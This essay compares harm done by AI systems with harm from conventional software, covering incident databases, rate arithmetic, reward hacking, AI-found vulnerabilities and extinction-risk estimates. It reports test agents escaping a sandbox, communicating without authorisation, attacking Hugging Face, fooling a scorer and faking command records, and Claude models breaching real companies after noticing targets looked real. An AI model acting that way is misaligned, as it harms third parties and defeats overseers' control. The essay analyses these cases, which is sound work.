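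The use of AI in cyberattacks is often suspected but not confirmed. In November 2026 attackers broke into the Canadian system that handles export permits for goods such as firearms, and the government thinks they used AI tools. The breach affected about 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*. Canada's defence minister confirmed that the attackers had stolen data, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026).

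In the same week, a cyberattack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, reports that benefit and pension payments continued and that the department had no evidence that personal details had leaked. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that this was an assessment made before investigators had finished their work.

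Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

### When the laboratories' own models broke in

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, models had entered the systems of three real organisations, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

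In these tests, the models were instructed to find hidden information on a fictional network and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that Claude Opus 4.7 obtained the real company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In two of the four runs involved, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the target looked real, but treated it as part of the exercise and carried on.

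Anthropic says that none of the models tried to escape or copy themselves elsewhere, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. The harm was unauthorised access, exposed data and cleanup work. These details come from Anthropic, which caused the incidents, but it had some reason to be candid because the organisations involved could have contradicted it.

Other cases are less certain. BetaKit reports that in early October 2026 the research organisation Transluce warned Canada that an AI system appeared to have tried to break into the country's national archives. Atherton lists two cases at Meta that did not involve a break-in by a model. A customer-support chatbot reportedly let outsiders take over well-known Instagram accounts, and an internal agent gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees not authorised to see it.

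### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for it to qualify. They also include events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, up from fewer than 100 a year before 2022. Each incident counts once, whatever its size, so the strike on the Iranian school adds as much to the total as a machine that skipped and misread graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona.

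The database's count depends heavily on its editors. They added 101 entries between August and October 2025, according to Atherton's earlier roundup, and 108 in the next three months. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026. Part of the increase to 148 comes from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, which accounts for at least 15 of the new entries. Atherton explains that reports of fake election videos there led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some of the other new entries concern events from years earlier, including one dated January 2020.

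The OECD's monitor is much larger because software does the sorting. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a commercial service groups the world's news articles by event. The OECD then retrieves the events that mention AI, without checking whether the articles are true. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the remaining events, then labels each article separately, and the most common article label becomes the event's final category. An "incident" is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

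On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries. Of the 20 most recent, ten were incidents and ten were hazards. Eight of the hazards were warnings or forecasts, including one by Elon Musk that AI could drive humanity extinct. Anyone who cites the total as a count of harm is therefore also counting warnings. The total rises when people worry more about AI, and campaigners can then cite it as a reason to worry. None of the ten incidents involved a recorded death. Two were fake pictures of actors, and one was a dispute over the use of a product database to train ChatGPT.

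The automatic summaries also contain errors. One of the 20 entries states as fact that the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was AI-assisted and disrupted pension services, but investigators had not confirmed that AI was used, and pensions went out as normal. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to enter the monitor as a new event, so a long court case can be counted several times. The total also sometimes falls. The OECD listed about 17,629 entries in a version that ran to 14 September 2026 but about 17,048 in one that ran to 16 September, perhaps because staff are relabelling older entries.

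Both databases show a steep increase, and some of it is probably real, since far more people use AI than in 2022. The OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. In a business survey in the Stanford report, the share of organisations that reported any AI incident stayed at 8 per cent in 2024 and 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

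The kind of incident has also changed. Researchers at MIT used a language model to classify the cases in the AI Incident Database. They found that the share of incidents people caused on purpose rose between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused by weak or unreliable systems fell. Programs that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of incidents. A fair comparison with software errors should leave most of these out, just as we don't count every fraudulent email as harm done by email software.

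### A smaller total can hide a higher rate

Conventional software has had decades to do harm, while most of the AI systems in these databases have had only a few years. Suppose a country's pharmacies have used a conventional program for 30 years to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. It has checked 6 billion prescriptions, and its mistakes have killed 300 people. A new AI checker handles 20 million prescriptions in its first year, and its mistakes kill ten. The conventional program has caused more deaths in total, but the AI checker causes ten times as many per prescription.

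Conventional program: 300 ÷ 6,000,000,000 = 1 death per 20 million prescriptions

AI checker: 10 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1 death per 2 million prescriptions

The AI checker has caused one-thirtieth as many deaths as the old program, but it is ten times as dangerous per use. If it took over all 200 million prescriptions a year, it would cause about 100 deaths annually, compared with ten for the old program. The AI checker's rate is based on only ten deaths, and bad luck might have doubled that number. But even if its true average were five deaths a year at its current level of use, it would still be five times as dangerous per use as the old program.

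The calculation works because both programs do the same job, so a prescription is a natural unit for both. Real systems that do different jobs have no common unit. Waymo counts miles, a chatbot company counts users or conversations, and a bank might count loan decisions. Nobody can say how many chatbot conversations equal one flight under the control of a Boeing computer. The comparison makes sense only within a task, such as driving a taxi, where the AI may turn out to be safer than what it replaces.

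Many failures also count as both AI failures and ordinary software failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The part of the system that had learned from data detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. In the conventional parts, Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and they had written a rule that delayed emergency braking for one second to avoid false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The death can reasonably be counted under either AI or software, but anyone adding the two totals must count it only once.

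The same goes for the recent cyberattacks. If an AI tool gets into a government system through an old flaw in ordinary code, the theft of documents is a harm from both AI and bad software. Krasner's $2.41 trillion estimate already includes such losses. As programmers use AI to write more conventional code, AI will introduce a growing number of ordinary bugs.

### Near misses and the duty to report them

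A near miss shows that a route to harm exists, but not how often that route ends in harm. Since July 2026 it has no longer been reasonable to doubt that a model in a test would break into a real company. Anthropic's review is unusually helpful because it gives a rate, six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500), but this rate is hard to apply elsewhere. The review covered runs in which a model might have had internet access, so the rate among runs that did have it could be much higher. On the other hand, the models were told to attack something, and office assistants normally aren't, so the rate in everyday use could be far lower.

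People can also read the same near miss in opposite ways. In December 2026 the OECD's monitor recorded that defenders had stopped automated attacks on two Greek ministries. One reader might conclude that worse attacks are coming, and another that the defences work. Deciding which reader is right would require knowing how many attacks succeeded, but victims often prefer not to disclose them.

US law deals with this problem in aviation by requiring airlines to report incidents as well as accidents. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts this with the voluntary collection of AI cases. Since 2021, US regulators have required similar reports of crashes involving automated driving, which is one reason the record for cars is better than the record for chatbots.

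Reporting requirements are widening. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or recruitment, to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if the incident may have caused a death. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

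These duties would bring in cases that no journalist hears about, with logs that outsiders could not otherwise get. They would help less with fraud, because a company may never learn that criminals used its model. California's definition of a reportable incident includes a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it would probably leave out Anthropic's three cases. A law meant to catch near misses would have to require reports of them explicitly. It should also require companies to report how much people use each system, so that regulators can calculate incident rates.

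### Has software still done far more harm?

It depends on the harm. The table gives a judgement for each kind, using totals to date unless it says otherwise.

| Harm | Has conventional software done far more? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental deaths, all years | Yes | Fairly high |
| Accidental deaths per year at present | Unclear | Low |
| Money lost through failures | Yes | High |
| Wrongful prosecutions and debts | Probably | Moderate |
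| Fake sexual images and impersonation | No, AI has done more | High |
| Harm per use | Unknown | None |

Estimates of accidental deaths from software failures range from about 350 to several thousand, while the AI deaths with reasonably good evidence are in the tens, nearly all of them on the road. But the software deaths cover four decades, so the low estimate averages about nine a year and the high estimate about 100. Autopilot alone was involved in at least 13 fatal crashes in under six years, or more than two a year. If courts or researchers confirm even a modest share of the alleged chatbot deaths, AI's yearly toll could already match the low estimate for software, though it would still be well below the high one. The gap in totals could also narrow if investigators confirm that AI helped to select the Iranian school as a target.

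The financial gap is wider. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost more than all the AI thefts mentioned here combined, and the grounding of the 737 MAX cost several times as much as the update. The OECD counts Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books as an AI incident, but that money went from a company to the people it had wronged. The main reason to doubt the comparison is unreported fraud, since nobody has a good estimate of how much of it depends on AI.

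The Horizon software led to about 1,000 wrongful convictions, far more than the known wrongful arrests due to facial recognition. The comparison is closer for false debts because of the Dutch benefits scandal. For fake sexual images, AI has done more harm than ordinary software. Making them with ordinary editing software took skill and time, but schoolchildren now make them of their classmates with AI.

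## Do AI systems fail in ways that ordinary software does not?

Comparing the harm done by AI and by conventional software treats the two as the same kind of thing. Many people who want special rules for AI reject that, and Arkoudas sets out their case in the fourth of his essays. They argue that AI systems have new and very broad abilities, can learn, and depend on historical data, which may be biased, private, or owned by someone else. They also argue that the technology is changing very quickly.

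Arkoudas replies that being unusual is not a reason for heavier regulation. He compares AI with blockchain, a way of keeping shared records that nobody can secretly alter. People can use it to launder money or to track books lent among friends. He thinks the law should deal with the laundering, which is far older than blockchain. He also points out that the internet changed fast in the 1990s and the Clinton administration deliberately regulated it lightly, though he admits that online commerce differs from many uses of AI. He sees an advantage in historical data, because investigators can examine an algorithm's decisions much more thoroughly than a person's, as New York's regulators did with the Apple Card.

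Arkoudas is right that these features alone don't justify heavier regulation. But a difference can also matter because it stops regulators' methods from working. He approves of how aviation regulators oversee aircraft software under the DO-178C guidelines, which require engineers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A system that learned its behaviour from data has no specific code for each requirement, so engineers can't make those links in the same way.

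Later evidence has also weakened Arkoudas's 2024 argument that a model cannot build on past interactions because it stops learning when its training ends. As he said, the weights of a model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed while it is in use. But an AI agent, a model that can take a series of actions such as running commands, can save notes that a later agent reads. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 built on each other's work in this way for days.

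Arkoudas also quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2017 that learners "don't get to change the goals" people set them. Developers still choose what to reward in training, but they can only reward what they can measure, and a model may learn to get the reward in ways they would never have approved. Arkoudas's list of four features omits this gap between what developers reward and what they intend, which may matter more than any of the four.

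### Correcting a line and retraining a model

Suppose a hospital program calculates a child's drug dose at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A clinic that weighs children in pounds starts using it. One child weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms, but the program treats the 44 as kilograms.

Correct dose: 20 × 15 = 300 mg

Program's dose: 44 × 15 = 660 mg

A nurse notices that the dose is too high. A programmer enters the same weight, gets 660 again, and traces the error to the line that multiplies weight by 15. She adds a conversion from pounds, writes a test to check that the program now gives about 300, and reruns all the older tests to see whether she has broken anything else. She keeps the new test so that it will fail, and somebody will notice, if a colleague deletes the conversion next year.

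She could do this because the program gives the same answer each time, the faulty rule is written down somewhere, and the specification states the correct dose. A language model has billions of weights, and none of them is the rule for any particular behaviour. Developers first train it to predict more text than any person could check. One public collection, FineWeb, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take some 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Developers then usually give the model tasks, score its attempts automatically, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

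OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software during training without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the results. It found a flaw in this arrangement, gained access to the original and copied it. The copy matched, so the agent received a high score, and training made this kind of behaviour more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. In another example, from an experiment about ten years ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

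A hypothetical example shows how fast reward hacking can spread. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task 100 times. It works honestly in 90 attempts and succeeds in 9 of them. It cheats in the other 10 and also succeeds in 9.

Honest successes: 90 × 0.1 = 9

Successful cheats: 10 × 0.9 = 9

Cheats were only a tenth of the attempts but half of the high scores. If the developers train the model to imitate its high-scoring attempts, it will cheat about half the time. The next 100 attempts will produce 5 honest successes and 45 successful cheats, so after another round of training the model will cheat about 90 per cent of the time. Real training usually moves the weights in smaller steps, but in the same direction.

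The developers can close the hole the agent used, as in ordinary debugging, but the agent will still tend to look for holes. The developers can also build a detector and give no points for any cheating it catches. If it catches 80 per cent, a cheating attempt earns points 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.2), which is still better than the 10 per cent for honest work. Training will then reinforce whatever kinds of cheating the detector misses. With these numbers, honest work scores better on average only if the detector catches more than 89 per cent of cheating, or if the developers deduct points for cheating.

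Harsh penalties for shortcuts can also do damage, because a model might stop using legitimate ones or abandon tasks it could have solved. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, users often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to say where cheating begins. Nobody has written a specification that settles this for every task. The programmer with the dosing error didn't have this problem, because there was no other case in which anyone wanted the program to give 660 milligrams.

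It is also difficult to confirm that retraining has worked. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular behaviours, but they cannot yet read the weights and list everything the model will do, so they mostly have to test samples of its behaviour. If a retrained model cheats in none of 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At ten million tasks a day, that would be about 10,000 cheats a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble the tasks the model will be given in use, and a small change in wording can sometimes bring back a behaviour that seemed to have gone.

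### Ordinary code can be opaque too

Conventional software is often harder to repair than in the case of the dosing error, which comes from one line and happens every time. The Therac-25 error at Tyler depended on how fast the operator typed, so staff had to work out the timing before they could reproduce it. A large program may have millions of lines, many written by people who left the company years ago, and it may behave differently when two of its parts run in an unexpected order.

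A programmer can trace a fault only after someone has noticed it, and people can read code without knowing what it will do. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a security flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD has a strong reputation for security, and anyone can read its code.

Changes to conventional code also have side effects, as the FDA's recall study found, and specifications can be wrong, as the one for MCAS was. Programmers have good tools for containing these problems, including old tests, records of every change, and the ability to restore the previous version. AI developers can also restore an earlier version of a model, but they can find out which behaviours a change in the weights has altered only by testing for them.

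In one respect, AI models can be easier to examine than large conventional programs. Many write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it. This reasoning may leave out what produced the behaviour, but it was very useful to the people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was given a program to break into and had to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible.

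Agents that could not solve their tasks left notes for each other in an internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. They found a way through the service to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers, and copied private code and a limited amount of data. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the notes were among the 198 that no model had solved.

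Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, went to OpenAI's premises to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents mainly aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

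OpenAI identified four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence with impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. In one case, an agent wrote that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on. Some other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

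In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models did not know they were hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR later found that agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and had joined it anyway. The employee may still have been right that the agents did not set out to cause damage. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title as METR's report that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that their tricks were meant to fool the automatic scorer.

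METR's evidence of what the agents did is strong but has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, so they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or to study how training had produced the behaviour, so the account of the training comes only from OpenAI.

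### Bad engineering or a new kind of failure?

An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, kept them in a poorly secured environment, and turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. The essay compares such tests to prototype flights, in which engineers push an aircraft to extremes to learn how it fails.

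*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial republished by The Korea Times in October 2026, likewise attributes the recent incidents mainly to flaws in oversight and engineering, which known security practices could mitigate. A TechCentral.ie columnist blames routinely terrible security throughout industry and asks why the test machines had any physical connection to the outside world.

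OpenAI's own findings support much of this. A team at the company saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were doing the same, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT can cut their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold.

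That reduction, which comes from OpenAI's own experiments after the event, is large but not complete. If agents attacked infrastructure in one run in ten without these protections, they would still do so in one run in 1,000 with them. A company that launched 50,000 agents, the scale of OpenAI's tests, would then face 50 attacks instead of 5,000.

The case for a new kind of failure rests mainly on what happened when OpenAI tried to fix the problem. On 5 and 6 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software service, engineers removed shared passwords and blocked the paths the agents had used. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages and another to reach the internet. A conventional program that had misused the service would have stopped working when the engineers blocked its path, but the agents tried other paths because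 training had strengthened a general tendency to get around obstacles.

The poor security was still a cause of the attack, just as a single faulty sensor was a cause of the 737 MAX crashes. But it would have been harmless if the tests had used a conventional program that tried a fixed list of exploits, because that program would have failed the impossible tasks and reported the failures. OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about.

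The agents could do all of this without being conscious or having wills of their own. The TechCentral.ie column argues that AI cannot decide anything because it lacks a mind, and the Breakthrough essay focuses largely on volition, but a security team has to deal with the same intrusion either way. Safety depends on whether a system keeps working towards a result after someone blocks its first route, as these agents did.

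The Breakthrough essay also calls the concept of misalignment incoherent. It says critics of AI call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it breaks an instruction not to cheat. People do use the word loosely, and there is no single human will for a model to match. But in this case OpenAI had given the agents a particular program to attack, and they attacked another company, which no reasonable reading of the instructions allowed.

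The essay argues more convincingly that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers outside the company, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, but it too was running without the usual protections. Anthropic's three break-ins also happened during tests.

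The Bloomberg editorial calls continuous monitoring of behaviour a known security practice. For AI agents, however, OpenAI's monitoring consists largely of other models that read the agents' reasoning as they work, and a conventional program produces no reasoning to read. This method could also become less reliable, because it depends on records that a more capable agent might learn to falsify. METR found faked results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. These cases were small and obvious tests, and the agents showed no sign of trying to fake their reasoning.

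OpenAI's technical report supports both interpretations. It describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, but it also says that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Limiting access, separating systems and using several independent defences still work. So the Breakthrough essay and the Bloomberg editorial are largely right about the remedies, at least for now. They are less convincing when they treat the failure itself as familiar. The closest precedent is a human intruder or a dishonest employee, and nobody would normally call either a software error.

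### Models now write the code, and find the flaws in it

The agents got into Hugging Face through mistakes in ordinary code. AI models are changing how much ordinary code there is, who understands it, and how quickly someone finds its faults.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output. Output was measured as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) the company accepted per engineer each month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools.

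Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The gain was largest in newer code and barely present in old code. The company came close to its target in the tenth month, and by then labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Developers did not adopt the tools at random times, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also put no limits on spending and encouraged experiments, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

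The extra code strained its reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and when people reviewed a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. Yet the share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after acceptance.

The flat rates are good evidence against the view that AI fills a company's code with obvious errors, but the number of errors can still rise if the company accepts more changes. A company that accepts 1,000 changes a month and later reverses 2 per cent of them has 20 bad changes. If it accepts 2,000 and reverses the same share, it has 40. The changes at this company had also become larger. Reversal rates include only the errors that somebody found, and a subtle security flaw can stay hidden for much longer than ten months. Other research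 cited by He and colleagues is mixed. Some studies found that AI-written code was harder to maintain or that developers understood it less well, while a controlled experiment found that people who worked on the code later had no extra difficulty.

AI-written code is still conventional software. A programmer can open it, trace an error such as a wrong medical dose to a particular line, and correct it. But the programmer has to understand the program, and a reviewer who has approved thousands of changes without comment may understand very little of it. Errors in ordinary code are easier to trace and correct than errors in a trained model, but that advantage could therefore shrink even if AI makes no more mistakes per line than people do.

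Models are also finding faults in code that people wrote long ago. Anthropic claims that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to a program's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its security researchers say many are ten or twenty years old. Because Anthropic sells the models, confirmation from the software's owners is stronger evidence than its own announcements.

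In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, a predecessor of Claude Mythos Preview, found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox in the whole of 2025. Mozilla then fixed an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs with the help of Mythos Preview and other models, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The article adds that only a few months earlier, open-source projects knew AI-generated bug reports mainly as "unwanted slop", which was easy to produce but took a lot of time to check.

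The first evaluation with Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox. One reader of Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) took that number as a minimum, because later runs would probably find more. Another thought it mostly showed how poor the code and earlier security checks had been, and both readers could be right.

Researchers outside AI companies have reported similar results. *TitanCA* (2026) describes a project in which Singapore Management University and GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, used several language models together to search open-source software for flaws. It reports 203 confirmed zero-day vulnerabilities and 118 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. One group of agents looked for possible flaws and others filtered out false alarms, because developers who receive too many false warnings start to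 ignore all of them.

These discoveries complicate any comparison that treats conventional software as the older, better-understood danger. The flaw in OpenBSD lasted 27 years partly because finding it took rare skill and a lot of patience. Models make such work require much less of both, for attackers as well as maintainers. A bug that has never hurt anyone can therefore become dangerous without any change to the program. Maintainers can also fix it before a criminal finds it, so AI could eventually reduce the harm that ordinary software does.

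Much depends on how quickly fixes reach the machines that need them. Browsers update themselves, so most copies of Firefox receive a fix within days or weeks. A hospital scanner or a water pump's controls may run the same old code for years because nobody wants to switch them off or pay to have the new version checked. Once a fix is public, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and a capable AI model can do much of that comparison.

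## How can a speculative harm be compared with a measured one?

Investigators can count the patients whom a faulty radiation machine killed, but comparing such failures with a catastrophe that has not happened requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Multiplying that probability by the size of the harm gives the expected loss, which puts both harms on the same scale. People disagree about where the probability should come from and whether governments should act on a number that nobody can check.

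### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose software errors kill 1,000 people a year, and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected losses are equal when:

Annual probability × 8,000,000,000 = 1,000

Annual probability = 1.25 in 10 million

Above that probability, AI has the larger expected loss. To decide where to spend money, a government also needs to know what the money would achieve. Suppose it can afford one of two programmes, which cost the same. One prevents 10 per cent of the software deaths, or 100 a year. The other cuts the probability of the AI catastrophe by 0.1 per cent of its value, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 0.999 in 1,000. The programmes save the same expected number of lives when:

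Annual probability × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 100

Annual probability = 1.25 in 100,000

If the true probability lies between these two results, AI is the larger risk, but the software programme is still the better use of the money. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the break-even probability.

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 in 100,000 |
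| Software errors kill 100 people a year | 1.25 in 1 million |
| The AI catastrophe kills 800 million people | 1.25 in 10,000 |
| The software programme prevents 1 per cent of deaths | 1.25 in 1 million |
| The AI programme cuts the probability by 1 per cent | 1.25 in 1 million |
| The AI programme cuts the probability by 0.001 per cent | 1.25 in 1,000 |
| The AI programme has a 40 per cent chance of raising the probability by 0.1 per cent instead | 6.25 in 100,000 |

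The true software toll is probably closer to 10 or 100 deaths a year than to 1,000, which favours the AI programme. But the effect of the AI programme is much harder to estimate. A regulator can count accidents before and after a change to hospital software, but nobody can observe a 0.1 per cent fall in the probability of an event that has never occurred. Researchers can measure related things, such as how often AI agents attack systems they should leave alone, but someone still has to guess how much a fall in those attacks reduces the risk of catastrophe.

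Expected loss also doesn't distinguish between very different gambles with the same average. At break-even, the software programme saves about 100 people every year, while the AI programme has a one in 80 million chance each year of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Someone may reasonably prefer the software programme even though the averages match.

### What four quiet years rule out

About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, and AI has not caused a catastrophe. Suppose that these years were independent and equally dangerous. If the annual probability is *p*, the chance of four quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record rules out only values of *p* that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely:

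(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

The clean record therefore shows only that the annual probability is below about 53 per cent. This is no reason to think the risk is close to that high, but we can't use the record to distinguish a risk of one in ten from one in a billion. We would need about 240,000 years without an event to bring the bound down to the break-even probability of 1.25 in 100,000.

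We can learn even less from the real record, because AI systems have become much more capable over these four years. Also, nobody would survive an extinction to record it, so people looking back will always find a record without one.

Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle fleet had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. By the same calculation, that record ruled out only failure rates above about 12 per cent per flight. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) reports that NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The flight record was consistent with both figures, but the engineers had better evidence from the parts themselves, including rubber seals that worked badly in the cold.

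### Can anyone justify a probability?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI well enough for governments to rely on it. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely it is that someone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

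A good theory can let people estimate the risk of an event that has never been recorded. No recorded asteroid has threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how the frequency of impacts falls as their size increases. From this they can estimate how often a very large asteroid would hit, and data from nuclear tests help them to estimate how much dust it would raise. AI has had plenty of small incidents, but nobody knows of a similar relationship between their severity and frequency.

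The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to get around this by breaking the risk into steps and estimating the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had occurred. He gave a 65 per cent chance that powerful AI agents would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80 per cent chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40 per cent chance that safe agents would be much harder to build than unsafe but still attractive ones, and a 65 per cent chance that some unsafe agents would seek power in very damaging ways.

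0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

His estimate of existential catastrophe fell to about 5 per cent after he accounted for the further steps from this damage to permanent human disempowerment. The calculation helps show where people disagree, but each number in it is still a judgement.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the later steps. Many people expect AI agents to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to show AI agents would disempower humanity, one would have to show that the agents care almost nothing about the consequences. He examines informal arguments and a mathematical theorem and finds that neither establishes this.

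His objection gives good reason to doubt very high estimates, but refuting an argument for disaster does not make disaster improbable. Some of his evidence is also weak. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sensible moral reasons. But a model can recognise a limit and still cross it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

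Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't make up for a lack of data or theory when the event is very rare. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would call a one-in-a-million risk 1 per cent, overstating it by a factor of 10,000. Yet to show reliably that the other forecaster is better, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

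Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. Their political objection would apply even to unbiased estimates. They argue that governments owe the public an explanation when they restrict its freedom, and that a forecaster's opinion is not a sufficient one.

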